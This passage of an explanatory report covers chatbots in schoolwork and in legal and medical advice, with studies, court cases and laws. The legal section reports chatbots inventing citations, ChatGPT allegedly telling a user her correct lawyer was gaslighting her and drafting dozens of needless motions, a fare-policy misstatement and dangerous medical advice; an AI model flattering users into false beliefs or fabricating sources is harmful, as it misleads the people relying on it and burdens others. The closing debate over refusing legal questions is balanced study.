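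Karr and colleagues recommend treating the score as weak evidence and looking at drafts, revision histories and the student's own explanation of the work. An invented reference is better evidence than a score, because both the teacher and the student can look it up. It proves that the student did not check the reference, though not that a chatbot wrote the essay.

### A chatbot in maths class

Even a perfect detector would not show whether students had learned anything. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on this question, conducted with nearly a thousand students at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. The *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the paper in 2025.

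The earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the four 90-minute sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic on the board, and students then solved practice problems before taking an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems, and the practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades.

Only the practice period differed between classes. Some had their notes and textbook. Others also had "GPT Base", a plain chat window running on GPT-4, with an instruction to help the student solve the problem. A third group had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but received the correct solution and a list of common mistakes from the teachers. It had instructions to give hints and withhold the answer. These are the approximate average scores out of 100:

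| Help during practice | Practice problems | Exam without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and had no measurable effect on exam scores.

Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a "crutch". The most common message students sent was "What is the answer?" GPT Base also made many mistakes. When asked for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But students did not do clearly worse on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong, so there is no clear sign that it did harm by teaching them false mathematics.

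A chatbot that always got the answer right would remove the false content, but the loss in learning could stay the same, or grow because copying would be more rewarding. Students who had used GPT Base did not realize they had learned less than others, and those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done better on the exam than they would have without it.

### Later trials

A much larger Chinese study supports the same conclusion. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 secondary students in one county for up to 30 months. After students began to use AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Losses in high school and university entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size.

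About 80% of the AI users finished their homework so quickly, and with such good marks, that they had probably let AI do it. AI users who spent as long on their homework as other students lost little.

Strömberg and colleagues did not randomly assign students to use AI. They compare each adopter's scores with those of students who never adopted it, which removes fixed differences in ability. But a student who loses interest in school could both start outsourcing homework and do worse in exams, and the comparison would not remove that effect. The estimated losses are also far larger than those in most experiments, so their direction is more trustworthy than their size.

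Contractor and Reyes, by contrast, found that students scored higher on a test after studying with access to AI. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, this group scored 63.5%, compared with 56.3% for the other group. A week later it was still 3.9 points ahead, but that difference could be due to chance.

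The result is fragile. Each test had only five questions, and students in the AI group more often broke the rules during the first one. Without the students who admitted this, the effect on that test was about half as large. But the experiment suggests why the studies disagree. Contractor and Reyes judged from the chat logs that 61% of the AI users had worked with the chatbot, mostly by asking for explanations, and 9% had simply had it do the work. In the Chinese county, most users seem to have had AI do the work. The undergraduates also had a fixed amount of time and money that depended on their performance, so they could not use AI to finish early and leave.

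In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tried to give schoolchildren a reason to use AI well. More than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee practised maths on a learning platform, some with an AI tutor that avoided giving answers. Some also had to get three questions in a row right before moving on, so a student who had only copied a step would soon be stuck again. Under this rule, a week later, students with the tutor scored about three percentage points higher than those without it on the material they had practised first. The difference was only marginally significant, but the comparison was demanding because students without the tutor had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions.

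Across 14 other experiments that Contractor and Reyes collected, AI improved learning by an average of 0.19 standard deviations, a modest gain. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, whereas a student working alone with an ordinary chatbot to meet a deadline is closer to the GPT Base group.

### Knowing about errors and checking for them

Students who learn less from an assignment are also less able to spot a chatbot's mistakes. Sajjad, Mirza and colleagues (2026), in *The Verification Gap*, asked 373 medical students, doctors and faculty in Pakistan how they check AI-generated content in academic work. All but one or two used AI. About 59% usually did not verify its output before using it, and only five people verified nearly all of it. Medical students were the least careful, and 74% of them usually did not verify the output. Forty percent of those asked about references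 said they had never heard that AI can invent them.

The survey also included a scenario in which the user finds one invented reference. More than half of the respondents said they would delete it and keep the rest of the generated text, while 27% would check everything that remained. Deleting only that reference is a poor response, because a list with one invented reference tends to contain others.

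These figures need some caution because Sajjad and colleagues recruited people through WhatsApp and social media, so the sample may not represent Pakistani medicine. Nearly 94% also reported that they had found generated information to be false after verifying it, which is surprising if most of them usually don't verify. Some may have found an error once and checked nothing since, which would mean that experience of errors is not enough to create a habit of checking. People with research training were three times as likely to always disclose their use of AI, but not significantly more likely to verify what it wrote.

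### Permitting AI and changing the assessment

Stephenson and Armstrong recommend that universities set some assessments without AI and others where they expect students to use it. One reason is that a ban on AI in take-home essays is hard to enforce and penalises the students who obey it. Students will also encounter these tools at work, and they should learn to check the output before then. A teacher can mark this skill directly in an assignment that permits AI, for instance by having students correct every error in a generated answer and cite a source for each correction.

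No trial seems to have compared such a mixture with traditional assessment, so the evidence is indirect. The Turkish exam showed a loss that did not appear in the practice scores, and homework marks in the Chinese county rose while learning fell. Both findings are reasons to base grades on supervised work. According to The Decoder, Strömberg and colleagues suggest giving more weight to in-person exams and paying attention to how long homework takes rather than how good it looks.

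Supervised exams cannot test whether a student can spend three weeks reading and build an argument from 30 sources, but a conversation about a finished essay can test this in part. The teacher might pick three of the references and ask the student to find the passages that support the essay's claims, which would expose unsupported citations as well as invented ones. With 200 students at ten minutes each, that takes more than 33 hours, so large courses could probably do this only for a few important assignments.

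## Legal advice without a lawyer, and who is liable for wrong answers

People with a debt, an eviction notice or a benefits dispute often have nobody to ask whether a chatbot's answer is right, and in experiments they seem quite willing to act on what it tells them. If the answer is wrong, they usually bear the loss. A Canadian tribunal has made an airline pay for its chatbot's false statement about the airline's own fares. US courts do not appear to have decided whether a developer owes anything to a person who relied on a chatbot's general legal or medical advice, but several lawsuits filed in 2026 raise that question.

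### Problems without a lawyer

The US Constitution guarantees a lawyer to people accused of crimes, but not to tenants or debtors. The Legal Services Corporation, a non-profit set up by Congress, is the country's largest funder of civil legal aid. Its report *The Justice Gap* (2022), which drew on a survey of about 5,000 adults, found that low-income Americans received no legal help, or not enough, for 92% of their civil legal problems. Of those who had not sought help for at least one problem, 46% gave concerns about cost as a reason. PSLS's *2022 Justice Gap Report* (2022) adds that 74% of low-income households had at least one civil legal problem in the past year and 39% had five or more.

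Free legal aid reaches only some of the people entitled to it. In 2026 a family of four qualifies with an income of up to $41,250, but the organisations that the Legal Services Corporation (LSC) funds turn away 49% of the eligible people who ask for help, according to its *LSC says $2 billion needed* (2026). In April 2026 the White House proposed ending the grants.

The 92% figure is a share of problems, not people, and it includes problems for which nobody sought help. The corporation also cites it when asking Congress for money. Even if the true figure were much lower, many people who ask a chatbot a legal question would not otherwise have asked a lawyer.

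### Advice people say they would act on

Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Objection Overruled!*, compared a chatbot's legal advice with lawyers' in three experiments with a total of 288 people in the UK. Participants read 18 short cases about traffic, planning and property law, each followed by a piece of advice. GPT-4o had written half of the advice and lawyers the other half. In the first two experiments, participants rated how confident they would feel acting on each piece of advice, from 1 to 9. These are the average ratings:

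| | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, source hidden (50 people) | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| Experiment 1, source shown (50 people) | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| Experiment 2, source hidden (78 people) | 7.08 | 6.82 |

The preference for GPT-4o was statistically significant in both groups that did not know the source, but not in the group that did. In the third experiment, 110 other people guessed who had written each text and did better than chance.

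The preference is small, at most half a point on a nine-point scale. More importantly, telling people which advice came from a language model did not lower their confidence in it. If real users react the same way, labeling answers as generated by a model will do little to make them careful.

Schneiders and colleagues did not grade the advice for accuracy, but some of their examples suggest that the lawyers' advice was better. One person asked about a ticket issued under the "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o repeated this name and described an offence to match, while the lawyer worked out that the ticket probably referred to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984. Another person wanted to build a metal fence, but the council insisted on timber. GPT-4o recommended complying. The lawyer explained that a fence within certain height limits needs no planning permission, and that rules on colour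 and material apply only in special cases, such as conservation areas.

Participants had no legal problem of their own and could not ask follow-up questions. The three lawyers worked unpaid, and one of them co-wrote the paper. The experiments therefore show how persuasive the texts were, but not how people behave when their home is at stake.

### In court without a lawyer

More people now sue without a lawyer. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil filings in US federal courts. Plaintiffs without a lawyer accounted for 11.33% of filings before generative AI became widely available and 16.94% afterwards, and the increase remained after adjusting for earlier trends. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which software flagged AI writing in more than 18% of self-represented litigants' filings, though that figure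 depends on the software's accuracy.

There is no sign yet that chatbots help these plaintiffs win. Cohen-Sasson found no improvement in their success rate, and courts dismissed complaints flagged as AI-written more often and earlier. This does not prove that chatbots make complaints worse, because they also make it easy to file weak cases that people would once have abandoned. Those cases would lower the success rate even if every complaint were better written.

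The study also covers only people who sue in federal court. A tenant who needs to answer an eviction notice is a defendant, usually in a state court, and may benefit just from replying in time. No one seems to have measured how often chatbots help tenants do that.

Judges tend to treat self-represented litigants more gently than lawyers. These litigants account for most of the US entries in Charlotin's database, which lists 30 of them in decisions from 13 to 26 January 2026. Of these, 22 received a warning or no recorded penalty, two had to pay money, and one faced a recommendation that the court dismiss the case permanently. Of the 18 lawyers listed for the same period, courts referred two to the bar. In one Florida case, the court decided against a sanction, citing the fact that the plaintiff had no lawyer and had tried to correct the errors.

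Leniency is fair partly because checking is harder for people without a lawyer. A federal court in Montana ordered one litigant to file paper copies of every authority he cited. The court forced him to verify them but assumed he could get them. Liu and colleagues point out that many US decisions are available only through Westlaw or Lexis. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, so its courts can reasonably expect anyone to check whether a case exists. Liu and colleagues also complain that US courts' instructions for self-represented litigants don't cover hallucinations or the possible penalties, and recommend that courts add both, along with free tools for checking citations.

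### A company's own chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot's answer, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

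In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also rejected the idea that Moffatt should have opened the link, because customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more accurate than another.

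The ruling makes the company responsible for checking its chatbot's answers, but it does not bind other courts and may not apply widely. Air Canada wrote the policy that its chatbot misstated, so it could easily have checked the answer, and customers naturally expect an airline to know its own fares. OpenAI, by contrast, did not write eviction law and does not promise to know it. The customer's conversation with the chatbot also took place before ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may not have used a language model.

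### Warnings and advertising

*Walters v. OpenAI* began when a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely said that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. OpenAI (2023) argued that the journalist had misused the tool, ignored "repeated warnings" and known that the information was false.

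In May 2025 the judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Warnings that ChatGPT could make mistakes weakened Walters's case, because they made it less reasonable to take the summary as fact. His case was also weak because the journalist did not believe the claim, Walters had suffered no financial loss, and he had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. It would be a harder case if a user had read the same warnings, believed the answer and lost a home as a result.

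The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has instead acted against a company over its advertising claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the commission, the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. The commission's final order, from early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers, and barred it from comparing the service to a lawyer without evidence. The company can still sell legal help if it describes the service honestly. The commission did not have to find a customer who had lost a case because of a wrong answer.

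### Is ChatGPT practising law?

The best-known suit over unlicensed legal advice was filed by the insurer Nippon Life, the opposing party in a ChatGPT user's dispute. The user, Graciela Dela Torre, settled a claim for disability benefits with Nippon Life in January 2024 and gave up any right to sue again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer told her that this was not possible. According to the complaint by Nippon Life (2026), she gave ChatGPT the lawyer's reply and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT said that he was. She then fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

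The judge denied it in February 2025, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit". By then she had also begun a second lawsuit, to which she later added Nippon Life. According to the complaint, she filed 21 further motions in the old case and 44 motions and similar requests in the new one, all drafted by ChatGPT or with its help.

One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, supposedly a 2013 decision of a federal court in South Carolina. The cited volume and page contain other cases. When Nippon Life asked ChatGPT about the decision, ChatGPT supplied a summary. The Illinois Supreme Court did decide a real *Carr v. Gateway*, also about arbitration, in 2011, so the citation may be a badly garbled reference to that case. False citations are a minor part of the complaint. Nippon Life would still have had to pay lawyers to answer dozens of motions in a dispute it had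 already settled, even if every citation had been accurate.

If the allegations are true, the argument that a chatbot is better than nothing also fits this case poorly, because Dela Torre had a lawyer whose advice was correct.

Nippon Life is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages from OpenAI, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*. The insurer accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre abuse the courts and practising law without a licence. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit. It argued that ChatGPT is not a person and has no legal knowledge or skill, that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge hearing her own cases should deal with any bad arguments, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges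 Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026).

Kalish thinks OpenAI wants to rely on two incompatible claims, since it also told the court that ChatGPT advances access to justice. The claims are in some tension but don't contradict each other, because a legal textbook also has no licence or intentions and can help people in court. The comparison is limited, though, since a textbook does not read a lawyer's letter and advise the client about it. Kalish argues that a friend without a licence who did for Dela Torre what ChatGPT allegedly did would clearly have broken the law.

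Nippon Life replies that OpenAI, not ChatGPT, is the defendant and is responsible for its product. The wording of the law may still matter, because Nippon Life relies on an Illinois statute from the 1800s that forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise law. A separate Illinois act of 1917 bans corporations from providing legal services and seems a better fit, but Kalish notes that Nippon Life did not invoke it. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026.

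### Medical harm and the states' lawsuits

Users and their families have brought similar claims over medical advice. Scott Winters, the Florida man who had a blood clot in his lungs, sued OpenAI in July 2026. He accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence, and it responds that ChatGPT is not intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit by the parents of a woman who died in 2026. They say ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that controlled her seizures.

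Causation is harder to prove in these claims than it was in Moffatt's. Anyone could compare Air Canada's policy with what the chatbot had said and work out the difference in price. Winters will have to show that he would have gone to a doctor sooner without ChatGPT, and that an earlier visit would have prevented the harm. OpenAI will presumably point out that ChatGPT sometimes told him to get medical help.

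On 14 October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI over many alleged harms, including dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. The states also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". Like the Federal Trade Commission in the DoNotPay case, they are challenging what a company told the public, which may be easier to prove than the cause of one person's illness. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

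A lawyer in New York sued both OpenAI and court officials after being referred for discipline over AI errors in a brief. Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed the action and declined to take up the product liability claims against OpenAI, so the ruling does not settle whether such claims could succeed.

### What the terms say

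OpenAI tells users in its terms not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. On 29 October 2025, it changed its usage policies to prohibit tailored legal or medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Nippon Life stresses the date because the terms contained no such ban when Dela Torre began using ChatGPT. OpenAI said at the time that the change did not affect how ChatGPT behaves, and ChatGPT kept answering medical and legal questions.

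It is unclear whether this rule applies to someone who asks about their own eviction, or only to people who pass the advice on to others. Other developers have different rules. Google has told users in its terms not to rely on its generative AI for medical, legal or financial advice. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy required businesses that offer such advice to consumers to have a qualified professional review it, but this requirement did not apply to people asking for themselves.

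Terms like these probably protect developers more than users. Few people read them, and people who cannot afford a lawyer cannot follow an instruction to see one. The terms also conflict with how companies promote their products. OpenAI advertised GPT-4's success on the bar exam. According to Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Nippon Life presents this in its complaint as one reason Dela Torre believed ChatGPT could act as her lawyer.

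### Laws on chatbots that pose as professionals

Several US states have passed laws that apply whatever a developer's own terms say. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, forbids AI systems from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. In 2025, Nevada banned presenting AI as able to provide mental health care. Illinois banned AI from providing therapy the same year, though licensed therapists may still use it for tasks such as scheduling.

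A New York bill introduced in 2025, S7263, was broader. It would have made chatbot operators liable for substantive answers that only a licensed professional may give, in fields including medicine and law, and would have let people who were harmed sue for damages. Telling users they were talking to a machine would not have been a defence. Under that rule, the warnings that helped OpenAI in *Walters* would have given it much less protection.

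### Protection, or the loss of the only help

The basic argument for such limits is that people who need legal advice are badly placed to judge it. The Illinois Supreme Court gave the same reason for licensing in 1841, when it wrote of protecting people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders" (quoted by Kalish). A lawyer who gives negligent advice can be sued or lose a licence, while a chatbot's user may have no remedy. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that ChatGPT is defective because it is not built to stop at legal information and refuse to give legal advice. On this view, ChatGPT gave legal advice when it told Dela Torre that her lawyer was wrong.

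That line would be hard to draw well. A chatbot that never contradicted a lawyer would have protected Dela Torre, but it would also fail to warn clients about lawyers who really are wrong, including those who cite invented cases in their filings.

Opponents of strict limits reply that a refusal doesn't send people to a lawyer if they can't afford one. Suppose 40 out of 100 tenants would miss the deadline to answer an eviction notice without help. If all 100 asked a chatbot and followed its answer, and it gave 95 of them the right deadline, only five would miss it. A ban would spare those five a wrong answer, but 35 more tenants would miss the deadline. Unlike the five, who could point to the chatbot's answer in court, those 35 would have nobody to sue. Licensing laws also have a history tied to lawyers' self-interest. Kalish describes how lawyers came to face competition from corporations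 in the late 1800s, and lawyers still have an interest in keeping cheaper rivals out.

The calculation changes when an answer leads someone to give up a medicine or a valid settlement, because that person would have been better off with no answer. The calculation also leaves out what opponents such as Nippon Life pay to respond to bad filings.

The kinds of limit therefore deserve separate judgements. A ban on posing as a lawyer or doctor would not stop anyone from getting a useful answer, and OpenAI supports such a ban for automated clinicians. It may not make users much more careful, since the label mattered little to Schneiders and colleagues' participants. A ban on substantive answers would hurt people without a lawyer most, since people who have a lawyer could still ask theirs.

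Liability for damages falls in between, and its effect depends on the details. A developer that must pay for every harmful answer, but earns almost nothing from a correct one to a free user, has good reason to make its free chatbot refuse legal questions. Lawmakers could weaken that incentive by limiting liability for developers who take specified precautions. Liu and colleagues suggest building automatic citation checks into the free models, a precaution that would suit such a rule. The checks would catch invented cases, but not advice to reopen a case that a valid settlement has closed.
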